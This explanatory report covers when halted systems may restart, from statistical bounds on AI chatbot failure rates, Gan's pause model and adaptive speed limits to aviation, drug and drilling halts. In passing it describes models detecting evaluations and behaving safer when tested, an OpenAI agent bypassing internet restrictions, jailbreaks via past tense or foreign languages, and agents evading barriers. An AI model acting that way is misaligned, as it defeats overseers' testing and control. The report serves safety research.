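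The 95% describes the method, not any one system. If many chatbots, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1%, took a 300-question test, about one in twenty would finish without a failure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems, acknowledges that some chance of error always remains and argues that regulators must explicitly allow for it.

The same work warns of the opposite mistake, keeping a sound system switched off. Its certificate uses Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that holds very generally but tends to overstate the failure rate. With 300 clean trials, it excludes only failure rates above about 7%, and excluding rates above 1% takes roughly 15,000 clean trials. A regulator that relied on it could keep a sound system off even when the evidence would be sufficient under a sharper formula.

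### Replaying known failures

A natural way to check a repair is to rerun the inputs that caused problems, as OpenAI has done with its own models. The hospital would ask the chatbot the toddler question again, along with every other question known to have produced a dangerous dose.

Replaying the questions is a good test of the old fault, particularly if the hospital also runs them through the unrepaired version. If the old version fails and the new one passes, the repair probably made the difference. If both pass, the test could not have detected the fault. *R-BED* recommends this kind of comparison, with a safeguard switched on and then off under otherwise identical conditions.

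But the rule of three does not apply to replayed failures, because they are not a random sample of what patients ask. Passing 300 of them does not show that the failure rate in ordinary use is below 1%. Kaur argues that a clean result on one set of inputs places no limit on the failure rate for a different set unless the tester has reason to think the two are alike, and often they are not. When Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary users, and the test prompts might be closer to what real attackers write.

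A repair can also be too narrow. A model may learn to refuse a particular wording without becoming safer in general, and published attacks have bypassed refusals by putting a request in the past tense or another language. The repaired chatbot might answer the paracetamol question correctly and still give a dangerous dose of ibuprofen, or repeat the old mistake when a parent writes in Polish. The repair might also have created a new fault, which could not appear in any record of old failures.

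Skilled testers who search for new failures can do better than either replays or random questions. Suppose a team would report a serious failure 90% of the time if the fault remained and 10% of the time if it were gone. One clean report would cut the odds of a remaining fault by a factor of nine, lowering the hospital's p from 30% to about 4.5%, just inside the limit. Kaur estimates that an ordinary set of test questions might need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. Kaur chose the 90% and 10% rates for illustration, and real testers would have to measure their own. They could practise on the unrepaired chatbot, though a team that can find the old fault may still miss a new one.

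### When a system can tell it is being tested

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but they may not be. Test writers often produce many versions of the same question, and a system that gets one version right will probably get the others right too. With 25 versions of each question and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the results, Kaur's correction reduces 3,000 trials to the equivalent of about 880 independent ones, and the hospital's p rises from 2% to about 15%. Similarly, a hundred questions from an expert count as one trial if each builds on the last answer.

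A system that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them is more troubling. If it detects the test and behaves cautiously throughout, all the results depend on that one choice, so a thousand clean answers are little better as evidence than one. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot with the fault would recognize the trials and behave perfectly in them. Then p never falls below about 8%, however many clean trials the hospital runs, and the chatbot never qualifies for a restart on that evidence.

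Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that a long run of clean tests can eventually reduce confidence in safety software of the kind used in nuclear plants. They imagined an assessor who sees a 5% chance that test results tend to repeat themselves, and they took the most pessimistic view consistent with that doubt. As clean tests accumulated, the assessor's confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. In their model, even good software fails occasionally, so a very long clean run eventually looks more like a sign that the tests cannot reveal failures.

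How much this matters for current AI models is still in dispute. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites research linking more refusals and inflated safety scores to models' remarks that they are being tested. It also cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem, who changed how readily a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a formal assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

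Other findings are more reassuring. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how readily 25 models complied with requests in different contexts and found a gap of more than 1% in only five. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's remarks about being tested had limited effect on what it did. Testers therefore have to measure both whether a model recognizes a test and whether it acts on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured.

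The practical answer for a restart is to make trials hard to tell from real use. The hospital could run the repaired chatbot on real patients' questions and have a pharmacist check each answer before the patient sees it.

### Why restarting takes more than halting

Under the break-even rule, the same 5% limit would apply to both halting and restarting a system. In practice, restart conditions are often stricter than halt triggers, for several good reasons.

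Halting and restarting the chatbot also have costs. Suppose taking it offline costs the hospital 0.4, on the scale where a sound chatbot is worth 1, because the hospital has to warn patients and run a telephone line. The hospital should then halt a running chatbot only when p exceeds 7%. If bringing the chatbot back also costs 0.4, for retraining staff and informing patients, the hospital should restart it only when p is below 3%. The gap between the two limits keeps the hospital from switching the chatbot on and off each time its estimate of p changes slightly.

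Further testing may also be worth more than an immediate restart. At p = 4%, restarting has an expected value of 0.96 − 0.76 = 0.20, so it passes the break-even rule. But if one more test could settle whether the fault remained, the hospital would restart only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.96. The test would therefore be worth a delay that reduced the expected value by up to 0.76. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a similar medical model, developed by Pauker and colleagues in 1980, with two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, orders more tests between the two, and treats above the upper one.

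When failures are rare, a single failure can also be stronger evidence than hundreds of clean trials. With 520 trials and a suspected failure rate of one in 100,000, Kaur finds that one harmful output provides over 260 times as much evidence as a clean result. A halt justified by one dangerous answer can therefore take thousands of good answers to lift.

Finally, a halt casts doubt on the checks the system had already passed. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused other work with its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the company said it would resume only after verifying that the gap was closed and doing further red-teaming (deliberate attempts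 to make the system fail). Closing the gap was not enough to end the pause, because OpenAI's safety case had assumed that no such gap existed.

### Gan's model of pausing AI development

Stopping work on a new AI model raises a further problem, because the laboratory will build stronger models after the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides a growing supply of computing power among serving customers, making its AI models more capable and researching safety. The analysis covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe it considers is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

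Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from running a model of a given capability, and it builds up for as long as the model runs. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far the laboratory advances. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

A pause therefore removes step hazard but not state hazard. If the laboratory learns nothing during the pause and resumes on the same path, the pause only adds months of exposure to the current model.

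The regulator in the model wants to promise that the monthly hazard will stay under a ceiling, which Gan sets at about 0.049 for three companies together. It also wants to promise that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a rival might otherwise take the lead. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months of the laboratory's entire computing power, or about 17 months in all. Development would take 18 months at full speed and can take up to 30 with the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

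Gan proposes a policy called "learn-then-replay". The laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, the original research then takes 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the laboratory can use the rest for safety. The policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers receive no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have received from the laboratory's services over five years.

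Gan also gives three tests for whether a pause can keep both promises:

1. The hazard must not have exceeded the ceiling before the pause began.
2. The hazard from the model already running must stay under the ceiling during the pause.
3. The pause must be long enough to keep later hazards under the ceiling, and short enough to meet the deadline.

The third test is hard to pass. If the laboratory moved only its capability research into safety, and returned to its usual small safety effort afterwards, an immediate pause would need to last about 17 months, five months longer than the deadline allows. Learn-then-replay passes because the laboratory does more safety research under it, both during the pause and afterwards. In a variant with a looser ceiling, where later safety research is more productive and early knowledge partly loses its value, a 12-month pause works only if it starts between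 months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, the laboratory learns too little of lasting use, and if it starts later, the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling.

These numbers rest on assumed inputs. Gan took the 75% risk, the 18-month schedule and the one-year lead from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and describes the results as implications of those judgments, not estimates. Surveys of AI researchers have found much lower median forecasts of catastrophe, of 5 to 10%. The model also assumes that the danger ends once the final stage is complete. The more durable finding is that a ceiling on monthly hazard does little by itself to limit total risk, since a hazard that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe.

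### Speed limits that adapt to evidence

Gan's regulator has to commit to a rule before it knows how well safety research works. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a regulator that can change its limits as it learns. A firm expands a technology over time and learns about its dangers both by doing, because some effects appear only at a larger scale, and by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it would either gain more than society from success or suffer less from failure.

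An adaptive speed limit caps the scale of the technology at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose, given what it knows, if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The firm can operate freely below the cap and pays no tax.

The first theorem is that no other rule guarantees society a better worst-case result than the cap, whatever the firm might learn and however much it likes risk. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than choose the scale itself, so no rule can guarantee a better result than that choice gives. If the firm knows more, it may choose a scale below the cap. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any reason strong enough to hold it back is also a good reason for society.

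The second theorem is that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that has this guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. This matters for halts because a firm that expects the regulator to give in later has a reason to change its behaviour now.

Both results assume that technology is irreversible, meaning its scale can stay level or grow but never shrink. Going slowly is valuable in the model because it keeps open the option of stopping at a low level if bad news arrives. The assumption fits an AI model whose weights anyone can download, or knowledge of how to build a weapon. It fits the hospital's chatbot poorly, because the hospital can switch it off. A small trial of the chatbot is therefore less risky than the model implies, although any harm to a patient may still be permanent.

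A staged return is much like an adaptive speed limit, as long as the regulator widens use because of what it has learned and not because the firm is impatient. *Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), shows how impatience can be mistaken for evidence. Its worst case for society is a developer that learns nothing at first and then grows steadily more optimistic because no disaster has happened. The developer becomes just confident enough to continue, while a regulator with the same information would stop. A fixed limit on development protects society in this case. Neither paper specifies how high a limit should be for any actual technology, and the 2026 paper leaves open who should set it and how to enforce it.

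### What the models leave out

In these models, developers report test results honestly. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model lets a firm know more than the regulator, but the firm cannot interfere with what the regulator learns. Gan assumes that the laboratory follows the rules. In the hospital example, a chatbot that still had the fault would get through 3,000 trials without a dangerous answer about 5% of the time. A developer that discarded failed runs and started again would have an even chance of a clean run within 14 attempts, and could then report only that run. Kaur proposes that developers register their test plans and decision criteria in advance, which would make such selective reporting easier to detect.

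Commercial pressure affects the inputs to the break-even rule as well as the decision, and the rule gives different answers depending on whose losses count. If the company that supplies the hospital's chatbot would bear only a quarter of the harm from a bad restart, its L is 4.75 instead of 19, and its limit rises from 5% to about 17%. After 1,000 clean trials, when p is 14%, the company would resume and the hospital would wait, even if they agreed on the evidence. A company losing customers to a rival would also put a higher value on B, which would raise its limit further.

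The models also include only the harms that somebody has listed. Gan's 8% covers loss of human control, so it excludes, for example, the deliberate use of AI to make weapons. In the hospital's calculation, p refers to one known fault. Suppose that after 3,000 clean trials there is also a 5% chance that the repair introduced a different, equally harmful fault that those trials could not reveal. The chance of at least one fault is then about 7%, which is above the limit, and more trials of the same kind could not bring it below 5%.

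## Case reports from aviation, medicine and oil drilling

Regulators who end a halt can require a change to the product, a limit on its use, or both. Aircraft usually return with new parts or software, while medicines more often return unchanged, with new rules on who may take them and how doctors must monitor patients.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The flight recorder showed that false readings from a sensor had made the aircraft repeatedly push its nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, let other 737 MAX aircraft keep flying. The crew of the plane's previous flight had met the same fault and landed safely, and the FAA (2020) concluded from this that an average crew could cope. On November 7 it ordered airlines to give pilots a revised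 emergency procedure, and it told Boeing to work on the software.

One safe landing was weak evidence, especially because a third pilot in the cockpit had helped that crew. An FAA analysis from December 2018 estimated that without a repair the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. A congressional committee released the analysis a year later.

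On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union on March 12. The FAA waited until March 13, when satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage pointed to a link with the first crash. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), the FAA order that ended the grounding, describes this evidence as indicating "the possibility of a shared cause". US law allows the FAA to order an immediate halt on such evidence if it finds an emergency, but the agency must then begin a formal proceeding on the emergency at once.

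The cause was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted higher and farther forward, which made the control column feel too light when the nose was unusually high. MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it did so again five seconds after the pilot released the switch used to correct the tilt. After several rounds, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column. False warnings distracted them at the same time. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2020), many pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

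Boeing's new software reads both of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes high, and it can never move the stabilizer too far for the pilots to control the aircraft with the column alone. The review also found two dangers that had played no part in the crashes. A very unlikely computer fault would have required the pilots to react quickly, and some of the stabilizer's wires ran too close together. Boeing separated the wires and made each flight computer check the other's commands.

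The FAA had approved the original design, so it was partly checking its own earlier judgment. It made every finding of compliance itself instead of delegating some to authorised Boeing staff. It also appointed an advisory board with members from the Air Force, NASA and a transportation research centre, along with FAA experts who had not worked on the original approval. FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. Most of the test data still came from Boeing. The FAA ran about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. Independent reviewers can find flaws in such data, but they are less likely to notice that a test was never run.

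On November 18, 2020, the FAA lifted the grounding. That decision approved the design, but each aircraft already in service also had to pass its own checks. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required US airlines to complete these steps before an aircraft carried passengers again:

1. Install the new flight-control software and verify the part number on both computers.
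2. Install display software that warns pilots when the two sensors disagree.
3. Separate the stabilizer wiring.
4. Put the new emergency procedures into the flight manual.
5. Test both sensors.
6. Make a readiness flight.

The FAA estimated that the first five steps took at most 92 hours of work and cost up to about $11,600 per aircraft. Installing the repair was therefore a small part of the 20-month halt, and most of the effort went into designing the repair and showing that it worked.

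The readiness flight only had to reach 20,000 feet with the flaps retracted. Some airlines and the United Arab Emirates regulator found this requirement too vague, but the FAA had kept it brief on purpose. The flight could reveal problems in an aircraft that had been in storage for months, but almost nothing about MCAS, because an aircraft in normal flight never reaches the angle at which MCAS acts. The evidence for the new software came from simulator sessions and test flights in which pilots and engineers deliberately created the dangerous conditions.

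Pilots also needed new training, including time in a full flight simulator. According to an FAA timeline (2020), the agency's own staff had to inspect each newly built aircraft in person.

Some members of the public asked the FAA to ground the MAX permanently. The agency answered that the required changes corrected the unsafe condition, so it had no factual basis for keeping the aircraft grounded. It set aside complaints about other systems, and about Boeing's competence and motives, as unrelated to that condition. Defining the fault narrowly let the FAA determine when the grounding should end, but lifting it resolved few concerns about the rest of the aircraft or about Boeing.

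Later problems had other causes. In April 2021 the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2021) required repairs to some MAX aircraft because a manufacturing change had left cockpit equipment with poor electrical grounding. In January 2024 a panel filling an unused doorway came off a 737-9 in flight, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) barred the affected aircraft from flying until airlines had inspected them.

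### One repair, three regulators

Other countries normally rely heavily on the regulator of the country that designed an aircraft, but after the MAX crashes EASA insisted on its own assessment. Defense Mirror's *European Aviation Regulator Greenlights Boeing 737 MAX as Safe to Fly* lists the four conditions for a return that EASA set within days of the grounding. EASA had to consider both accidents sufficiently understood, approve the design changes and make them mandatory, and complete an independent review of the wider design, and flight crews had to be adequately trained. Like the FAA, EASA did not wait for the investigations to finish. Ethiopia had not published its final report when EASA lifted its ban on January 27, 2021.

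EASA wrote its own *Airworthiness Directive* (2021) instead of adopting the FAA's. The hardware and software were essentially the same, but some of the permitted uses differed. European airlines could not fly certain high-precision approaches, because Boeing had not run suitable tests of sensor failures during them. EASA allowed pilots a full second to recognize some autopilot problems, where Boeing had assumed half a second, and changed the minimum height for using the autopilot accordingly. It also let pilots switch off a false stall warning, which shakes the control column, and required coloured caps to help them find the relevant circuit breakers.

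The wider review justified some of this caution. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes simulator sessions whose results did not match Boeing's documents. It concludes that the weaknesses in how Boeing had developed MCAS "were not an isolated case". EASA approved the return anyway because it judged that none of the remaining problems made the aircraft unsafe. EASA and Boeing also agreed on later work, including a study, due within 12 months, of how pilots handle the cockpit warnings and a change to make the aircraft less dependent on its two sensors.

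Postponing work in this way lets a sound aircraft fly sooner, but the regulator loses its strongest means of pressure once the halt ends. EASA partly made up for this by tying several tasks to its approval of the next model, the 737-10. This was a slow way to apply pressure, as EASA had still not approved the 737-10 at the end of 2025.

China's regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), took longest. CAAC's *Corrective actions of Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) unsafe condition* (2021), issued that December, required the same software, wiring, sensor test and readiness flight, along with EASA's coloured caps. Chinese airlines did not resume flights for another 13 months. In September 2022, the regulator and Boeing were still discussing pilot training, Global Times reported. The first domestic passenger flight left Guangzhou on January 13, 2023, according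 to The Financial Express' *China's first domestic Boeing 737 MAX flight since 2019* (2023). The pandemic had cut demand for flights and relations with the United States were poor, so the delay is weak evidence that China applied a stricter safety standard.

### The Boeing 787 and an unknown cause

Engineers understood the fault in the MAX before they repaired it, but they could not fully explain the Boeing 787's battery failures of January 2013. A lithium-ion battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston, and nine days later another overheated on a flight in Japan and forced an emergency landing. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, and the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000. The FAA grounded the aircraft on January 16, and other regulators followed.

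Investigators could see that battery cells had short-circuited and set off their neighbours, but not why the first cell had failed. Boeing's engineers listed about 80 possible causes and changed the battery and its charger to address them. They also put the battery in a sealed steel box with a pipe leading outside the aircraft, so that a fire would get little oxygen and smoke could not reach the cabin. The FAA approved the design on April 19, 2013, and flights resumed that month. In their final report, published in December 2014, the US accident investigators attributed the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one cell, but they did not establish what had caused the short circuit.

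In January 2014 a battery cell failed in a 787 parked in Tokyo, and the enclosure contained the damage.

An earlier case shows how much the box mattered. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up near the Italian island of Elba, and the British airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets. Nobody knew the cause, so engineers listed the possible causes and made dozens of modifications to address them. Flights resumed on March 23. On April 8 another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. Investigators later found that metal fatigue had weakened the cabin, which the modifications had not prevented. Boeing's engineers also tried to prevent the 80 causes they had listed, but they added the box in case their list was wrong.

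Containing a fault can therefore be enough, even when its cause is unknown, if the barrier works whatever the cause. Engineers must be able to test the barrier by producing the failure on purpose, as Boeing could by overheating a battery inside the box. The system must also survive losing the part that failed. A 787 can fly without that battery, but the Comet could not fly without its cabin. Part of the MAX repair followed the same principle by limiting how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, which protects pilots from a false command whatever produced it.

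### Natalizumab

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which immune cells damage the nervous system, by keeping those cells out of the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in November 2004 on about a year of trial data. In February 2005, doctors found that two trial patients taking it with another drug had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that often kills or severely disables people. Its sellers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended it on February 28. A third case soon emerged in a patient who had taken it for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and whose doctors had at first diagnosed a brain tumour.

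Nobody could remove the risk of PML from the drug, because the effect that helps patients with multiple sclerosis also weakens the brain's defence against the JC virus, which causes PML and which many people carry harmlessly. But the companies could find out how common PML was among patients who took the drug. Yousry, Major and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of Patients Treated with Natalizumab for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, examined the records of 3,116 people who had taken the drug in trials and found no cases beyond the three already known. They estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 after an average of 18 months of treatment, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000.

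Many patients wanted to accept that risk. Natalizumab had cut relapses by about two thirds in its main trial, and at a public meeting in March 2006, patients asked the FDA's advisers to bring it back. The advisers unanimously recommended its return, and the FDA allowed sales to resume on June 5, 2006, after a 15-month halt.

The drug returned unchanged, but under much stricter rules. Doctors could no longer combine it with other drugs that affect the immune system, and the FDA generally reserved it for patients whom other treatments had failed or harmed. Every American prescriber, pharmacy, infusion centre and patient had to enrol in a registry called TOUCH. Before each monthly infusion, a nurse went through a checklist of possible symptoms of PML. Doctors had to assess each patient three and six months after the first infusion, and every six months after that.

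These rules did not stop PML, and new cases began to appear in 2008. By the end of February 2012 there were 212 cases among 99,571 patients worldwide, or 2.1 per 1,000. That was twice the earlier estimate, though within its margin of error. The trials had followed few patients for more than two years, and the risk rose with longer treatment.

The larger numbers also let researchers work out who was in danger. In *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues (2012), who worked for Biogen Idec, combined reports from ordinary use, clinical studies and a Swedish registry. They sorted patients by whether their blood contained antibodies to the JC virus (a sign of past infection), whether they had previously taken immune-suppressing drugs, and how long they had taken natalizumab.

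| JC virus antibodies | Earlier immunosuppressants | Months of treatment | PML cases per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Any | 0.09 or fewer |
| Yes | No | 1–24 | 0.56 |
| Yes | No | 25–48 | 4.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 1–24 | 1.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 25–48 | 11.1 |

The highest rate was more than a hundred times the lowest. Patients without antibodies could take the drug with little risk of PML, while those in the highest group had good reason to consider stopping after two years. In January 2012 the FDA added antibody status to the drug's label and cleared a blood test for it. The American registry later helped make treatment safer. *Risk of natalizumab-associated PML in patients with MS is reduced with extended interval dosing* (Ryerson, Foley and colleagues, 2019) used its records to compare infusion schedules. Patients infused about every six weeks had roughly a 90% lower risk than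 those infused every four. The study was observational, so other differences between the patients might explain part of that gap.

Much of this knowledge could only come from using the drug again. If natalizumab had stayed off the market until doctors could predict PML, they would have had too few cases to learn how. But some of the patients who supplied the data became ill. Exposing patients to this risk was easier to defend because they knew about it and stood to benefit from the treatment themselves.

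### Ixchiq

A technology brought back under restrictions can also fail quickly. Ixchiq is a vaccine made from a weakened live form of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain. The FDA approved it in November 2023 under an accelerated procedure. Its maker, Valneva, had shown that it produced antibodies but still had to confirm that it prevented disease. About 3,500 people had received it in trials, only a few hundred of them over 65.

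By May 2025, health authorities had received 17 reports of serious illness after vaccination in people aged 62 to 89, two of whom had died. On May 9 the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over. The FDA ended the pause on August 6. It approved a new label that limited the vaccine to people at high risk of exposure and advised against it for most American travellers.

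Sixteen days later, on August 22, the FDA suspended the vaccine's licence for all ages. The agency said the vaccine appeared to be causing illness resembling chikungunya, and it attributed one death from brain inflammation directly to the vaccine. It also noted that Valneva had not yet confirmed the vaccine's benefit. The company said the suspension followed four new reports of serious illness outside the United States, three of them in people aged 70 to 82.

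Four reports added to an existing concern might justify such a change, particularly if they were more serious or more clearly linked to the vaccine. But the decision-makers had also changed. Vinay Prasad, who had left his post as the FDA's head of vaccines in late July, returned to it between the two decisions. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the reversal came from new evidence and how much from a different judgment of the old evidence. The reason might have been clearer if the label had stated what kind or number of new cases would halt the vaccine again.

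Europe had similar safety data and decided differently. In May 2025, the European Medicines Agency barred the vaccine for people aged 65 and over. It lifted that restriction in July and advised doctors to use the vaccine only where the risk of chikungunya was significant. The break-even rule can explain the difference. Chikungunya rarely spreads within the mainland United States, so most Americans had little to gain from the vaccine. The French island of Réunion had a large outbreak in 2025, so the vaccine could be worth much more there, even with the same side effects.

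### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and the well leaked oil for nearly three months. On May 28 the Interior Department suspended all exploratory drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which stopped work at 33 wells. The suspension included the other operators, which had not had an accident and whose rigs, equipment and crews varied.

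Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply ships for the rigs, sued, and on June 22 the federal judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. He found that the government had probably acted arbitrarily, because it had not explained why one rig's failure meant that all the others were dangerous, or why it had set the threshold at 500 feet. He asked whether one dangerous aeroplane would make all aeroplanes dangerous. The department's safety report had also implied that outside engineers supported the moratorium, when several of them publicly opposed it.

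After the ruling, the department withdrew the order on July 12 and issued another that halted much the same drilling until November 30. The new order defined the affected rigs by their equipment instead of by water depth. The department also gave fuller reasons, arguing that the industry had not shown it could stop a similar leak and that the spill was already using most of the available clean-up equipment. Feldman later held the department in contempt for defying his ruling, but an appeals court reversed him in 2012 because the new order had not broken the terms of the injunction.

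The department lifted the moratorium on October 12, seven weeks early. Companies had to meet new safety rules, including outside inspection of the equipment meant to seal a well in an emergency, and show that they could contain an underwater blowout. Few could do so yet. On February 28, 2011, soon after industry groups had containment systems ready, the department issued the first deepwater permit for a well of the kind it had halted. Feldman had also ordered the department that month to decide on several delayed applications. In practice, the halt had lasted nine months, twice as long as the official moratorium.

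The moratorium did less economic damage than some had feared. A government study in September 2010 estimated that it had temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs around the Gulf, about half as many as an earlier internal estimate, partly because companies kept their crews on. Some rigs left for other countries. Seahawk Drilling, which went bankrupt in February 2011, blamed slow permitting in shallow water, which the moratorium did not cover. ATP Oil and Gas, which went bankrupt in 2012, blamed the moratorium but also had heavy debts. A halt can therefore harm companies outside its legal scope, and its effects are difficult to separate from a company's other troubles.

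### Comparing the cases

| Case | Trigger | Restart condition | Who verified it | Length of halt | Later harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Two crashes with a possible shared cause | New software and wiring, pilot training, checks of each aircraft | US, European and Chinese regulators | 20 months in the US, 22 in Europe, 46 in China | None known from MCAS; other faults in 2021 and 2024 |
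| 787 | Two battery failures | Changed battery in a sealed, vented box | FAA | 3 months | A cell failed in 2014, but the box contained it |
| Natalizumab | Brain infections in trial patients | Restricted prescribing and a registry | FDA, with outside advisers | 15 months | 212 infections worldwide by February 2012 |
| Ixchiq | Serious illness in older people | Narrower label | FDA | 3 months, with a new halt 16 days later | New serious cases |
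| Deepwater drilling | One explosion and spill | New safety rules and proof of containment | Interior Department | 4.5 months, or 9 until the first permit | No comparable blowout known |

The length of these halts depended less on the number of deaths than on what had to be done before restarting. Of the two aircraft, the 787 returned sooner because a battery box was easier to build and test than new flight-control software. Natalizumab was unchanged when it returned, but it stayed off the market for 15 months because researchers first had to check thousands of patients. In practice, drilling resumed only once the containment equipment existed.

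The table can't be used to estimate success rates, because its five cases are famous and well documented. Four of them ended in a lasting return, but replacing the 787 with the Comet would make restarting without a known cause look reckless. The last column also can't show which precautions were necessary. No one knows whether the 787 would have had a serious fire without the box around its battery, or whether a large blowout would have followed if drilling had continued. Large blowouts are so rare that a few years without one would have been likely either way.

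### What carries over to AI

Copies of an AI model share their faults, as aircraft of one type do. If one copy gives dangerous advice because of its training, every other copy can probably do the same. This strengthens the case for halting them all at once. Feldman found no such case when the government halted dozens of different rigs. The case is also weaker for halting models from several companies, unless evidence shows that they have the same fault.

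Mechanics had to install the MAX software one aircraft at a time, but a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can also repair it faster, by replacing it for every user within hours. A bad repair would reach everyone just as quickly, so the company would have to decide to bring the model back in stages, which happens anyway when each aircraft is repaired separately. Models that people have already downloaded are harder to change, because the developer cannot make every user install the new version.

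AI often lacks the fixed design that aviation regulators certify. The FAA approved a particular version of the flight-control software and required mechanics to check its part number, and any later version needs its own approval. Developers may update a model every few weeks, and its behaviour also depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and the documents it reads. A regulator could approve one frozen version in one setting, but the approval would no longer apply once either changed. AI also has no established sequence of steps for restarting, since Perez found no AI instrument that fully sets out when operation may resume.

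Where engineers cannot explain a model's fault, natalizumab may be the closer precedent. A developer could bring the model back for the users who benefit most, keep a register of them and use any further harm to learn who is at risk. The developer would need to identify its users, which many AI services do not do, and those users would need to understand and accept the danger. Patients on natalizumab took the risk of PML themselves, but an AI system's mistakes may hurt people who never chose to use it.

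The hospital could also contain the problem by adding a simple program that blocks any answer recommending more than the maximum safe dose, whatever made the chatbot suggest it. Like the 787's box, this barrier can be tested directly, in this case by feeding it dangerous answers. It protects only against overdoses, so it would not stop the chatbot from telling a patient to skip a necessary medicine. A capable AI agent may also find a way around a barrier that its developers tested only against accidental failures.

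## AI systems halted by public authorities

Public authorities have halted AI systems under laws written for other purposes, such as data protection, road safety and export control. Before allowing a restart, an agency can usually demand only the changes that its own law covers. A privacy regulator can make a company rewrite its privacy notice, but it would struggle to demand proof that the company's chatbot gives safe medical advice.

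### ChatGPT in Italy

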